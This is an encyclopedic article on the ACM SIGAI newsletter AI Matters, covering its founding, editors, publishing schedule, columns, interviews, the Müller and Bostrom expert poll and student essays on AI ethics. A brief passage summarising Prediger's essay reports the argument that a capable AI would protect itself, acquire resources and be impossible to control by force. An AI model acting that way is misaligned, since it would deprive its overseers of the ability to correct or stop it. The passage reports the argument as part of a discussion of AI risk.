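# AI Matters, the newsletter of ACM SIGAI: founding, editors and content

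## How AI Matters began and who has edited it

AI Matters is the newsletter of SIGAI, the special interest group on artificial intelligence within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). ACM is a learned and professional society for computing, and each of its special interest groups covers one branch of the subject. AI Matters' *Table of Contents* (2025) lists SIGAI's membership fee as $11 for students and $25 for everyone else. Members include academic and industrial researchers, software developers, end users and students, according to *ACM SIGAI*, a profile on AIhub, a non-profit AI news website that SIGAI helped to found. The group sponsors conferences, gives awards and has published AI Matters since August 2014.

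AI Matters differs from a peer-reviewed journal mainly in that its editors and small editorial board review submissions themselves, rather than relying on reports from outside specialists. They edit accepted submissions for relevance, clarity and length. The formal requirements in ACM SIGAI's *AI Matters* (2021) are light. An article needs a title of at most 15 words, a summary and author biographies of at most 50 words each, and a body of 1 to 50 pages.

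Authors keep their copyright but give ACM a non-exclusive, perpetual, worldwide right to print, post and store the piece, and to let readers make personal copies for noncommercial, educational or research use. If somebody wants to republish an article, ACM refers them to the author. ACM stores the articles in its online archive, the ACM Digital Library, each with a DOI, a permanent identifier that journal articles also have. Even the page of jokes and puzzles in the September 2015 issue has one, so a DOI doesn't show that an AI Matters article was peer-reviewed.

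### Older titles and a new name

SIGAI started in 1966 under the name SIGART, long before AI Matters. According to ACM SIGAI's *History*, the group first published the SIGART Newsletter, which later became the SIGART Bulletin and then the magazine Intelligence. The magazine ran from spring 1999 to 2001, according to its library record, ACM's *Intelligence new visions of AI in practice* (1999).

AI Matters is at most an indirect successor to the SIGART Bulletin, though it is often described as its replacement. The magazine Intelligence replaced the Bulletin and apparently kept the older numbering, since its first issue was volume 10, number 1. AI Matters began in August 2014, about 13 years after Intelligence ended. It started at volume 1 with its own ISSN (the number libraries use to identify a periodical), and its first editor presented it to readers as new, without mentioning any predecessor.

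By then the group had also changed its short name, though its full name stayed the same. Gil, Das and Epstein, the group's chair, vice-chair and treasurer, proposed the change to members in *From SIGART to SIGAI*. They argued that people inside and outside computer science now knew the field as "AI". They also reported that the chairs of all the other SIGs and ACM officials had agreed in a routine review that "SIGART" did not readily bring artificial intelligence to mind. The officers wanted students, other ACM members and the outside world to recognise the group more easily, and they gave its nearly one thousand members 30 days to comment.

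The letter is undated and could have been written before or after Yolanda Gil's re-election as chair in 2013. SIGART became SIGAI no later than August 2014, when the first issue of AI Matters carried the new name.

### The first issue, August 2014

The founding editor was Kiri Wagstaff, a senior machine learning researcher at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena who also served as a tactical planner for the Mars rover Opportunity. In her welcome, which follows AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2014), Wagstaff wrote that the newsletter was meant to carry ideas and announcements of interest to the AI community and, she hoped, to point readers in new directions. She described nine kinds of article, including dissertation briefings and opinion pieces, and asked readers to send in their own.

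Gil had larger ambitions for it. Her essay for the issue, "Artificial Intelligence: No Longer Just for You and Me", opens with the claim that AI was no longer an exotic research speciality. As evidence, she cited familiar products such as Apple's assistant Siri, IBM's Jeopardy-winning Watson and self-driving cars. She also drew on a few days as a judge at the 2014 Intel International Science and Engineering Fair, a competition for high school students. About two-thirds of the hundred or so computer science posters were on AI, and Gil found thirty or so more in other fields that related to AI. The AI judges gave their top award to a simulation of the spread of disease and their second to a program that grades prostate cancer from images. Their third choice, a student who had used machine learning to study how gene mutations alter proteins, went on to win the fair's top award. Many of the students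 had worked alone and learned about AI from the web.

From this Gil concluded that SIGAI had to look beyond academic research to practitioners, people who adopt AI in their work, and students. She also wanted the field to interest the public in important developments, as astronomers, biologists and physicists do. She wrote that SIGAI's officers were already working with ACM committees that dealt with computer science teachers, policy makers, hobbyists and groups in other countries. One science fair, with projects that earlier rounds had selected as among the best in the world, is weak evidence about the general public. It better supports her narrower point that young people were taking up the subject without anyone in the profession recruiting them.

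The issue was fairly short, ending on page 24 according to *AI Matters, Volume 1*, an entry in the dblp computer science bibliography. In the rest of the issue, Sanmay Das, Susan L. Epstein and Gil announced a careers website and an annual conference for young researchers. The conference was to meet for the first time in Austin in January 2015, alongside the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a separate society with which SIGAI shares several events. They explained that computer scientists often knew little about jobs outside universities and had no organised job market like that of economics and finance, where employers hold first interviews with candidates at one annual meeting. Vincent C. Müller and Nick Bostrom contributed a shortened version of their poll of experts on the future of AI. Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso, the presidents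 of two AI organisations, reported on a New York meeting about how the field's many sub-disciplines and conferences might coordinate.

Another item was about archaeology. Robert G. Reynolds and colleagues simulated the movement of caribou herds across a ridge that now lies under Lake Huron, and combined the simulated routes with ethnographic records to predict where prehistoric hunters would have built structures. The simulation produced two choke points where the spring and autumn migrations converged, and the most complex hunting structure found so far on the ridge is at one of them. The remaining items were a notice of a book on airline disruptions, pictures from a robot football competition and a visualisation of how information about the 2011 Fukushima earthquake spread.

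The first editorial board had seven members: Wagstaff, Das, Epstein, Gil, Alexei Efros, Doug Lange and Xiaojin (Jerry) Zhu. Four of them wrote for the issue, and all seven were still on the board in September 2023.

### Seven editors

The table lists the earliest and latest issues that can be tied to each editor, written as volume (issue). Eaton and everyone who joined after McGovern may have served for at least one issue longer than shown.

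| Editor | Affiliation while editor | Earliest issue | Latest issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiri Wagstaff | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | 1(1), August 2014 | 2(1), September 2015 |
| Eric Eaton | University of Pennsylvania | 2(1), September 2015 | 4(1), 2018 |
| Amy McGovern | University of Oklahoma | 2(2), December 2015 | 6(1), May 2020 |
| Iolanda Leite | KTH Royal Institute of Technology, Sweden | 5(1), 2019 | 7(2), 2021 |
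| Anuj Karpatne | Virginia Tech | 5(4), February 2020 | 9(3), September 2023 |
| Ziyu Yao | George Mason University | 9(3), September 2023 | 10(1), March 2024 |
| Ella Scallan | Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence | 11(3), May 2026 | 11(4), July 2026 |

Eaton and McGovern, often thought of as a pair, took over at different times. Wagstaff was still the only editor-in-chief on the masthead of AI Matters (2015) in June 2015. In September, AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2015) listed Eaton as editor-in-chief, with Wagstaff staying on beside him for one issue. The December front matter, AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2015), listed McGovern as co-editor and Wagstaff as an ordinary board member. By the last issue of 2016, the masthead of AI Matters gave both Eaton and McGovern the title of editor-in-chief, although they signed their letter in that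 issue as editor and co-editor. The titles vary like this for years, and the differences seem to matter little.

The newsletter changed more under these two than under anybody else before the pause. Eaton's first issue introduced a humour section. In *Welcome to AI Matters, Volume 2, Issue 4*, Eaton and McGovern (2016) then announced an education column, a series of interviews with AI researchers, and a blog where anybody could read and comment on selected articles for free. The next issue added a column explaining current terms and another on policy (AI Matters, *Annotated Table of Contents*, 2017). Until then, AI Matters had consisted mostly of whatever people submitted. With regular columns, the editors could count on some of each issue in advance.

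Access to the newsletter also widened. According to SIGAI's 2021 list of back issues, the first issue and every issue from 2(4) onwards can be downloaded in full from the group's site. For the six issues in between, the site has only the front matter, and the full text is in the ACM Digital Library.

The editors advertised for a new co-editor-in-chief in the first issue of 2018 (ACM SIGAI, *AI Matters*, 2018, contents list). Leite filled the post between that issue and the first of 2019, by which time Eaton had left. She had published an article on empathic robots in the newsletter in March 2015. According to Koenig, Das and colleagues (2019) in *ACM SIGAI Activity Report*, the officers' reasons for the appointment were that it raised the number of women and of people from outside the United States in SIGAI's leadership and made the newsletter more international. They also reported that AI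 Matters had gained more column editors, with separate people responsible for the interviews, the events pages, and the education and policy columns. The first issue of 2019 also included a crossword.

Karpatne's arrival gave AI Matters three editors for a short time. McGovern, Leite and Karpatne (2020) jointly signed *Welcome to AI matters 5(4)*, and all three signed again in May 2020. In September 2020 only Leite and Karpatne signed, so McGovern left during that summer. The overlap probably made the handover easier, but no particular change in content coincided with it.

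Yao's appointment is harder to date. It came between the middle of 2021, when Leite and Karpatne were the editors, and September 2023, when the masthead in AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2023) listed Yao and Karpatne as co-editors and Leite among the former editors. According to SIGAI's annual report in the same issue, a column of short summaries of recent papers had by then returned after an absence, under Dongkuan Xu of North Carolina State University.

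Scallan is the first editor who does not come from a university or a research laboratory (Wagstaff edited the newsletter from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory). Researchers used to put the newsletter together alongside their own work, but Scallan belongs to an organisation that exists to explain AI research, the Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence. The association is behind AIhub and is named in the site's copyright line. SIGAI has been tied to AIhub since 2019, when Koenig and colleagues described the group as a founding member and expected the two to exchange articles and news. Since Scallan's appointment, they have also had a person in common.

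SIGAI's web pages are poor evidence of when Scallan became editor-in-chief. The page for the October 2025 issue, ACM SIGAI's *AI Matters* (2025), still lists Leite, Karpatne and Yao as editors-in-chief. The page for the March 2024 issue, ACM SIGAI's *AI Matters* (2024), lists Scallan, although Yao signed that issue's welcome. The website seems to add whichever list is current, or once was, to pages about older issues. Scallan compiled the conference reports for October 2025, was editor-in-chief by the time ACM SIGAI's *AI Matters* (2026) appeared in May 2026, and wrote the editor's letter in July.

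The lists of board members also conflict. The May 2026 list has six members: Das, Epstein, Gil, Wagstaff, Nicholas Mattei and Larry Medsker, who has long written the policy column. It no longer includes Efros, Lange and Zhu. The July page, ACM SIGAI's *AI Matters* (2026), includes all three, omits Medsker and gives Wagstaff's affiliation as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory instead of Oregon State University. The July list has exactly the same names as the March 2024 page, so the May list is more likely to be correct.

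### The schedule, the pause and the return

SIGAI has always described AI Matters as a quarterly, and in 2021 the submission deadlines were the first of March, June, September and December. Each of the first five volumes has four issues. Volume 6 has only three, for May, September and December 2020, according to dblp's *AI Matters, Volume 6*. That makes 23 issues from August 2014 to the end of 2020, compared with the 26 that a strict quarterly would have produced.

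Some issues came out later than their cover dates. The "summer 2016" issue links to a blog post of 2 October 2016, so it cannot have been finished in the summer. Its editors promised more dissertation abstracts for an autumn issue, but these came out in winter 2017. With that winter issue, Eaton and McGovern aligned the volumes with the calendar year, but the fourth issue of the same volume did not come out until 2018. The last issue of 2019 came out on 13 February 2020. Still, SIGAI's annual report for 2022–23 lists four issues in the year, two from volume 8 and two from volume 9, so the newsletter was still quarterly shortly before the pause.

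The issues were carrying fewer items, however. AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2019) lists eleven items in the first issue of 2019, including an interview, two longer contributed papers and a crossword. The September 2023 issue had four: a welcome, the annual report, the policy column and conference reports. Issue 10(1), which SIGAI posted on 28 March 2024, also had four, and Yao alone signed the welcome. Nothing more appeared until October 2025, about a year and a half later. At the advertised rate, five or six issues would have come out in that time.

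Mattei and Das (2025), the current and previous chairs of SIGAI, called this "a short pause" in *Letter from Chairs* and gave no reason for it. They listed what they hoped to print and said all of it depended on members' contributions. Together with the short issues of 2023 and 2024, this suggests that a lack of material, or of people with time to gather it, contributed to the gap. But that is an inference, and a change of editors could explain the gap just as well.

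The chairs promised a new vision, a broader scope and a different format. They wanted AI Matters to serve researchers, working professionals and students, which is close to what Gil had asked for in 2014. Besides conference reports, they planned research highlights, opinion pieces, themed articles, tutorials, book reviews, career advice and competitions, and they invited members to propose regular columns. They also asked for lighter pieces such as puzzles, jokes and funny encounters with language models. Authors would also be able to place suitable pieces on AIhub and its robotics counterpart, Robohub, and AIhub's staff would help those who wanted advice on writing for a wider public.

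All this was to start with the following issue. The October 2025 issue consisted mainly of conference reports and of papers by undergraduates and their mentors on word games such as Wordle and Apples to Apples. Issue 10(1), published just before the newsletter stopped, had already carried the call for a student research challenge on word association games.

Since its return, AI Matters has more or less kept its schedule, with four issues from October 2025 to July 2026. Its volumes again don't match calendar years, because volume 11 includes issues from both 2025 and 2026. The July issue has a letter from Scallan, interviews with two winners of a dissertation award, an article on ethics and policy co-authored by Medsker, and conference reports. It has no tutorial, book review or puzzle, so the chairs have only partly achieved the broader scope they announced. SIGAI posted the issue on 29 July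 2026, and it appears to be the latest as of early December 2026, although on a quarterly schedule the next one was due in the autumn.

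## Regular features: interviews, research summaries and education

Anybody could submit to any of the nine article categories that Wagstaff described in 2014, and no issue had to include them all. Three were about research. A dissertation briefing is an extended abstract by a recent PhD graduate, a paper précis is a short summary of a recently published paper, and an AI Impact article describes a system or method that has made a difference outside AI research. A tutorial introduces a concept or technique to students and newcomers. Opinion pieces discuss disputed questions or reply to earlier articles, and by 2021 ACM SIGAI preferred them to have more than one author. The other categories were book announcements, event reports, news, and videos and images.

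Each column the editors added from 2016 on had a fixed subject and usually a regular author or editor, who had to find material for every issue.

### Three issues compared

The contents pages of the first issue of AI Matters marked articles with a letter for their category. Judging by the order of the letters, the eight items after Wagstaff's welcome covered seven of the nine categories. Gil's essay was an opinion piece, the careers announcement was news, the poll of experts was a paper précis, and the study of prehistoric hunters was an AI Impact article. The issue had no tutorial and no dissertation briefing, only an invitation to submit one.

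By spring 2017, columns had come to outnumber research submissions in AI Matters. Issue 3(2) had a welcome, six columns and four dissertation abstracts, which were the only research submissions. The columns covered coming events, an interview, policy, education, a puzzle and news from a local ACM chapter (Northeast Ohio in this issue). The contents legend had grown from eight symbols to twelve, with new ones for education, "hot topics", humour and "spotlight", the editors' other name for the interviews. The issue had no opinion piece, book announcement or AI Impact article.

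The April 2026 issue, 11(3), came out in May and has a page of news, a letter from Scallan and an interview with the researcher Jonathan Frankle, according to its contents list (AI Matters, 2026). The previous issue, in January, has a letter, SIGAI's annual report, two interviews, a policy column and conference reports (AI Matters, 2026). The next issue, in July, has the same kinds of content except the annual report (AI Matters, 2026). Neither the January nor the July issue has a research summary by the researcher who did the work. Readers now learn about new research mainly from interviews, which the editor can arrange without waiting for submissions.

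SIGAI kept the old categories after it introduced the columns, but by 2021 they served mostly as labels. That year it still put a category above each item, with the column's name below it. The policy column came under news, and a column called Applied AI Matters came under paper précis.

### Summaries of research

SIGAI offered new PhDs dissertation briefings as a way to make their work better known. It set no page limit, but the nine briefings in the first two issues of 2017 were each two pages long, according to dblp's *AI Matters, Volume 3*. Four of the five in the winter issue were about robots, including Alessandro Roncone's on how a humanoid robot with artificial skin can learn to represent the space around its body. That issue was the last in a run of special issues on doctoral work, but the editors continued to invite abstracts for ordinary issues.

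A paper précis was for all AI researchers, including those in areas far from the author's. AI Impact articles were for a wider audience, and SIGAI required that people outside AI research be able to follow any technical content. The three-page article on prehistoric hunters by Reynolds and colleagues drew on a large amount of work.

The ridge beneath Lake Huron was a corridor of dry land 9,000 years ago, according to *A 9,000-year-old caribou hunting structure beneath Lake Huron* (O'Shea, Lemke and colleagues, 2014). The hunting sites now lie under more than 120 feet of water, where searching is slow and expensive, so the archaeologists needed a way to choose where to look. Reynolds's team simulated the caribou herds, using computer game technology to recreate the ridge as a three-dimensional landscape, according to Wayne State University's *Robert Reynolds*. They used agent-based modelling,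 in which each simulated individual follows its own rules and the group's movement results from their combined behaviour. They combined this with a cultural algorithm, a search method that Reynolds had devised. It improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations, as evolution does, but also keeps a shared store of knowledge, which the best candidates update and which guides the next generation.

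Archaeologists found a structure, the Drop 45 Lane, at one of the simulated choke points, and O'Shea and colleagues described it in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The find makes the study a good example of AI that was useful to another science, though one match can't show how often such predictions would fail. The summary on the newsletter's contents page wrongly called the site the oldest known hunting ground in the world. Archaeologists have found hunting sites that are hundreds of thousands of years older.

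### AI Buzzwords Explained

AI Buzzwords Explained, which began in winter 2017, was similar to the old tutorial category, except that the editors planned to have an expert explain a current topic in every issue. The column appeared in three of the four issues of volume 3.

The first, by Daniel Garijo in issue 3(1) of AI Matters, was about scientific workflows. Garijo started from the difficulty of reproducing experiments, citing a survey of more than 1,500 scientists in which over 70% said they had at some point failed to reproduce a colleague's work. A scientific workflow records every computing step in an experiment and how the steps depend on each other. Researchers usually draw it as a graph, with the tasks as points and the dependencies as arrows.

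Garijo described two ways to preserve such a workflow. The first is to document each step, along with the origin of the data and of every intermediate result. A reader can then understand the method even after the original software stops working, but may not be able to run it again. The second is to pack the software, inputs and settings together in a container or a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. The experiment will then run, but a user may not see how it works. Garijo also mentioned a compromise that puts each step in its own container.

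Hang Ma and Sven Koenig wrote the second article, on multi-agent path finding, which means planning routes for several robots or other agents so that each reaches its destination and no two collide. For example, if two robots have to pass each other in a corridor one robot wide, the shortest route for each is straight ahead, but they would meet in the middle. One has to wait in a side passage, and a planner that works out each route separately doesn't take that into account.

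Planning all the routes together avoids this, but the computation needed grows quickly as robots are added. At each step, a robot on a grid can move in up to four directions or stay where it is, so ten robots have up to 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, combinations of moves for a single step. Much of the research is about finding good routes without considering most of these combinations. The column's third article, by Ferdinando Fioretto and William Yeoh, was on distributed constraint optimisation, in which several agents choose their own settings but try to find the best combination for the whole group.

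### Interviews with researchers

The early interviews, in a series called AI Profiles, featured people with established careers. McGovern and Eaton interviewed Jim Kurose, who ran the computer science directorate of the US National Science Foundation, then Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin and the roboticists Maja Matarić and Ayanna Howard. They wanted to include people from universities, industry and government, and asked readers to suggest names.

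Stone's interview in issue 3(2) is mostly about his life. He became interested in AI on a school trip, when a professor showed the pupils triangles and squares and said nobody knew how to write a program to tell them apart. He applied to four PhD programmes and was accepted only by Carnegie Mellon's. He thought he would otherwise have joined the Peace Corps or Teach for America. He advised PhD students to enjoy the freedom to pursue a single idea, though he did not expect his own students to believe him.

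The editors also asked why he had helped to found a company, Cogitai. Stone's field was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He said it had long been a niche subject, but recent advances had convinced him it was time to work on problems that could only be tackled in a commercial setting. His co-founder Mark Ring had proposed a company based on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning as it encounters new tasks. Stone didn't say which problems he had in mind or why a university couldn't tackle them, and the editors didn't press him, so readers get little help in judging his decision.

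In 2026 the interviews turned to winners of the dissertation award that SIGAI gives jointly with AAAI, and to their research. The January issue featured Jiajun Wu, who won the 2019 award, and Aishwarya Agrawal, who received an honourable mention. Wu's dissertation was called "Learning to See the Physical World". Agrawal's was on visual question answering, in which a system answers a question about a picture, such as how many people are in the room. The delay let both look back on their dissertations after years of further work in the field.

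Frankle's interview, "Embracing Empiricism", starts from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that made him known. According to this hypothesis, a large neural network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task about as well on its own, provided it began with the same initial values. To find such a "winning ticket", a researcher trains the whole network, removes the connections with the smallest weights, resets the rest to their starting values and trains again. If the smaller network matches the original, most of the connections were unnecessary for that task. But the method requires training the large network first, so it does not by itself reduce the computation needed for training.

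Frankle thinks AI's central problem is knowing whether it works. This is a natural view for someone whose best-known result came from experiments rather than a proof. In 2017, Stone had instead described the main obstacle as finding the right place to work on hard problems. If Frankle is right, the problem will remain even as systems become more capable, because someone still has to establish that they do what their users need.

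Akari Asai and Noah Golowich, joint winners of the 2025 award, followed in July. *Interview with Akari Asai* (Scallan, 2026) describes her work on augmented language models, which learn to use other models and tools. A retrieval-augmented model looks up relevant documents and uses them to write its answer, so it doesn't rely only on its training. Asai contrasts this with a monolithic model, which works alone. Her research produced OpenScholar, an open-source model that helps scientists combine findings from large numbers of papers. *Letter from the Editor* (Scallan, 2026), which introduces the interview, calls OpenScholar's summaries accurate but gives no error rate. Looking up documents can supply newer facts and lets readers check them, but the system can still choose a poor source or misread a good one.

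Golowich studies the theory of learning in games, which are any situations where each participant's result depends on what the others do. Learning is harder in a game than alone because the other participants are learning too, so a strategy that used to work may stop working. The theory applies to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several systems learn by trial and error in the same environment.

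### The education column

AI Matters printed at least one article on teaching before it had an education column. According to dblp, Mehran Sahami wrote in March 2015 about the place of AI in a set of 2013 curriculum guidelines for computer science. The column's main author in 2017 was Todd Neller of Gettysburg College, who studies how programs play games and how to use games in teaching.

Neller began with lists of resources. The winter column covered free materials on AI in general, the spring one machine learning and the summer one deep neural networks. In the spring column, he explained whom each book suited. He recommended one textbook to undergraduates who wanted a gentle start with practical exercises, another for its emphasis on probability, and a third to people studying alone without much background. He also ordered the methods from simple statistical ones that are easy to interpret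 to more flexible ones that often predict better but are harder to understand. Readers could add suggestions to a wiki.

Neller also thought that students needed practice, so he pointed them to datasets and to Model AI Assignments, a repository of exercises that teachers can use in class. In issue 3(4), dated winter 2018, Joshua Eckroth wrote the column, on adaptive planning. Eleven authors contributed teaching ideas from a programme for new and future AI teachers, which they had taken part in at the 2017 Symposium on Educational Advances in Artificial Intelligence (EAAI).

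EAAI also runs research challenges in which undergraduates work on an open problem with a mentor. A later education column reviewed the past, present and future of these challenges, and AIhub republished it. Results from the challenge on word games fill much of the October 2025 issue. This challenge is easy for a student to understand but can lead to quite different research problems. In Wordle, a player has six attempts to guess a hidden five-letter word and learns after each one which letters are right. A program can keep a list of the remaining possible words and choose the guess likely to eliminate the most.

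This approach doesn't work for Apples to Apples. One player, the judge, turns up an adjective card, the others each offer a noun card, and the judge picks whichever fits best. The only standard is the judge's taste, so a good program has to estimate which associations a particular person will find apt or funny. Students also have to decide how to test it, since a program that does well with one judge may not do well with another.

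By 2021 the column also covered topics beyond teaching AI. That year, Carolyn Rosé wrote about AI's impact on education and how research, policy and practice could work together. The column had disappeared by the September 2023 issue, before the newsletter paused. The January and July 2026 issues have no education column, and Mattei and Das did not list one among their plans for the relaunch. The undergraduate papers from October 2025 are its closest successor so far.

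### Events, annual reports and puzzles

Conference reports have outlasted most other features, perhaps because SIGAI sponsors new conferences every year. The first issue of 2018 included a long account by Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei of the first conference on AI, ethics and society, with links to papers and talks. The reports of July 2026 include attendance and other statistics from two conferences and a notice of a third, to be held in France that October.

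From 2017 a separate column, AI Events, listed upcoming conferences. Its first author, Michael Rovatsos, shortened the organisers' own descriptions, so the column was a calendar rather than an independent guide. His first column listed twelve events, including a contest to write a program that could guess a city from short written hints. The contest's organisers took the hints from online games that people had won, which ensured that the puzzles were solvable.

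SIGAI's annual reports are about the group itself. Sixteen people signed the summer 2017 report. The report in the January 2026 issue covers July 2024 to June 2025, a year in which AI Matters did not appear.

The humour pages required some knowledge of AI. Tom Williams, who also had a dissertation abstract in the spring 2017 issue, wrote its puzzle, "My Favorite Marvin", which required solvers to know about Moore's law, Kalman filters and game theory. The puzzle is listed as a crossword in the contents but is an acrostic, in which solvers copy the letters of their answers into a numbered grid to form a quotation. The first letters of the 25 answers spell "Music, Mind and Meaning" and "Minsky", so the Marvin of the title is Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI.

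## The expert poll and student essays on AI risk and ethics

The first issue of AI Matters included a poll in which Vincent C. Müller and Nick Bostrom, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked experts when AI would be able to do most human jobs and whether the consequences would be good or bad. Three years later, eight student essays on the ethics of AI took up almost half the pages of two issues.

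### The Müller and Bostrom poll

Some people at the time expected superintelligent AI within a few decades, with serious risks for humanity. Others ignored the idea or thought it was science fiction. Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how expert opinion was distributed. Their three-page article in AI Matters is a short version of a longer paper, which they asked readers to cite instead.

They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for AI that equals or outperforms an ordinary person in most professions. The definition depends on what a system can do, so respondents didn't have to decide whether a machine really thinks. It leaves some doubt about whether manual work counts. A respondent who included plumbers and nurses among the professions would have had to imagine capable robots as well as capable software, and would probably have given a later date.

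Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to four groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI)
- participants in two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle many different kinds of task (AGI)
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN)
- the 100 most cited authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search (TOP100)

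They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to name the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The table gives the median answers and the average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity.

| Group | Replies | Median year, 10% chance | Median year, 50% chance | Median year, 90% chance | Bad or extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
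| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

The overall 31% consists of 13% for a bad outcome and 18% for an extremely bad one, which included existential catastrophe. Respondents put the probability of a good or extremely good outcome at 52%. Their median estimate was a 75% chance that superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability in almost every field, would follow HLMI within 30 years, and a 10% chance that it would follow within two years.

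About two-thirds of the replies (115 of 170) came from people who had attended conferences organised by Müller, Bostrom or both. This affects the estimates of harm more than the dates. Three of the groups put the 50% date at 2048 or 2050, and only the AGI group, which Müller and Bostrom described as defined by a belief in early HLMI, put it at 2040. But the two conference groups thought a bad outcome much more likely than the Greek association or the most cited researchers did, a difference that the overall average of 31% doesn't show. The AGI group gave an extremely bad outcome a 24% probability, compared with 8% among the most cited researchers.

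Nonresponse is a further problem with the poll. In the Greek association, nine out of ten people didn't reply. People who find a question interesting are more likely to answer it, and they may also expect HLMI sooner, but the poll can't show how much this changed the results.

Even those who replied disagreed widely. Their answers for the 50% date had a median of 2040, a mean of 2081 and a standard deviation of 153 years. Some very late dates pulled up the mean, so the median is the better summary. But Müller and Bostrom's plain-language version, that experts expect HLMI to be more likely than not between 2040 and 2050, overstates how much they agreed.

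The newsletter's contents page made the results sound even more definite. It said that nearly a third of the experts had strong concerns about the effect on humanity, but in the article's abstract, one in three was the probability that the experts gave to a bad outcome. These findings differ, since an average of 31% could come from a group in which everyone is slightly worried or from one in which a third are certain of disaster. The contents page also said that experts predicted machines would surpass human intelligence before 2080, but it left out the probabilities. That date probably comes from adding 30 years to 2050.

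The dates are now mainly of historical interest. Müller and Bostrom took their list of most cited authors from May 2013, so the poll is older than AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go, and much older than today's language models. The respondents gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, so the fact that it didn't arrive by then doesn't show that they were wrong.

### The student essay contest

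ACM SIGAI announced an essay contest on the responsible use of AI in December 2016. It asked students to name the one or two most pressing ethical, social or regulatory issues in AI and explain what governments, industries or organisations could do about them. Entrants had to be student members of SIGAI and could write up to 5,000 words. They had to cite their sources, but SIGAI wanted their own informed opinions rather than summaries of other people's. SIGAI extended the deadline from 1 March to 31 March 2017.

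The judges looked for depth of insight, creativity, technical merit and novelty. SIGAI offered five prizes of $500 and five 45-minute Skype conversations with well-known researchers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google. The winners chose among these in random order. One winner reported talking to Norvig about autonomous weapons, automation and jobs, and AI tools for programmers.

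In *Winners of the ACM SIGAI Student Essay Contest*, Mattei named eight winners and ten reviewers, at least three of whom read each essay. The announcement doesn't give the number of entries, so it is hard to tell how selective the contest was.

Four essays appeared in the summer 2017 issue, 3(3), and filled about 35 of its 64 pages. The other four filled 28 of the 64 pages in the winter 2018 issue, 3(4). The contest gave the editors, who usually had to look for contributions, more than sixty pages of material.

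### Prediger on the speed of AI progress

Lukas Prediger, a master's student at RWTH Aachen University, argued in the summer issue of AI Matters that the effects of AI depend largely on how fast it develops. If automation removes jobs gradually, the people who lose them have time to retrain, and those still working can support them. If one wave of automation quickly follows another, many people lose their jobs at once, and machines may take over the new jobs before people learn to do them. Regulation is also slow because nobody can foresee a technology's effects in detail, so governments have to adjust as those effects appear.

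Prediger therefore wanted researchers to measure and forecast AI progress so that governments could prepare for the most disruptive changes or, if necessary, delay them just long enough for people to adapt. He admitted that nobody knew how many breakthroughs human-level AI would require. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had based forecasts on the growth of computing power, but some of the milestones he predicted had not been reached on time. Prediger suggested working out several scenarios in detail and revising them as evidence came in.

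Scenarios can help a government decide what to prepare for, but to time a delay well, it must also know when the event will happen. Müller and Bostrom's respondents left 53 years between their 10% and 90% dates, which is far too wide. A delay would also have to bind competing companies and countries, or the work would move elsewhere. Prediger called for global coordination but compared the problem to climate change, which he thought the world had so far failed to solve. His case for monitoring is stronger than his case for forecasting, since regulators benefit from knowing what AI can already do even if nobody can predict what comes next.

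Prediger's essay also covers superintelligence. He accepted the argument, made by Bostrom and others, that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. People could not control such a system by force, so its goals would have to include human values from the start. One popular proposal was to have the system learn these values by observing people. Prediger worried that people often don't live up to the values they claim to hold. Programs that learn from ordinary text pick up its prejudices, and humans dominate and sometimes kill animals that are too weak to resist. A superintelligent system might learn to treat humans the same way.

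He concluded that people might first have to settle their own conflicts over values, which they may never do. He also treated learning from behaviour as if it were close to copying it. A system could also learn from how people regret, criticise and punish bad behaviour, though it would still have to work out whose criticism to follow.

### Rahtz and Verdiesen on autonomous weapons

Matthew Rahtz, a master's student in Zurich, had expected to write about unemployment but changed his mind while reading about it. He drew on the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that the first 80% of the results takes about 20% of the effort. In 2015, one talented hacker built a basic self-driving car in about a month. Tesla replied that getting such a system 99% right was fairly easy, but it had to be 99.9999% right. Rahtz expected trucks to need a human driver in difficult conditions long after they could handle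 a motorway in good weather, which would give society some warning.

Driving suits this argument unusually well because a rare mistake can kill somebody. In much office work, a person can check and correct a program's output, so a less reliable system is already useful. Partial automation can also eliminate jobs. If a truck drives itself for most of the night, a company may need fewer drivers even though every truck still has one.

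Rahtz thought autonomous weapons, which can decide to kill without a human's approval, were more urgent. Drones whose remote operators make that decision don't count. He acknowledged that autonomous weapons could keep soldiers out of danger, and that weapons programmed to follow humanitarian law might behave better than people under stress. But he feared that once one country deployed advanced autonomous weapons, an arms race would follow, prices would fall, and some of the weapons would end up with criminals or oppressive groups. Making the weapons very accurate wouldn't remove this danger, since accuracy also helps people who want to commit murder.

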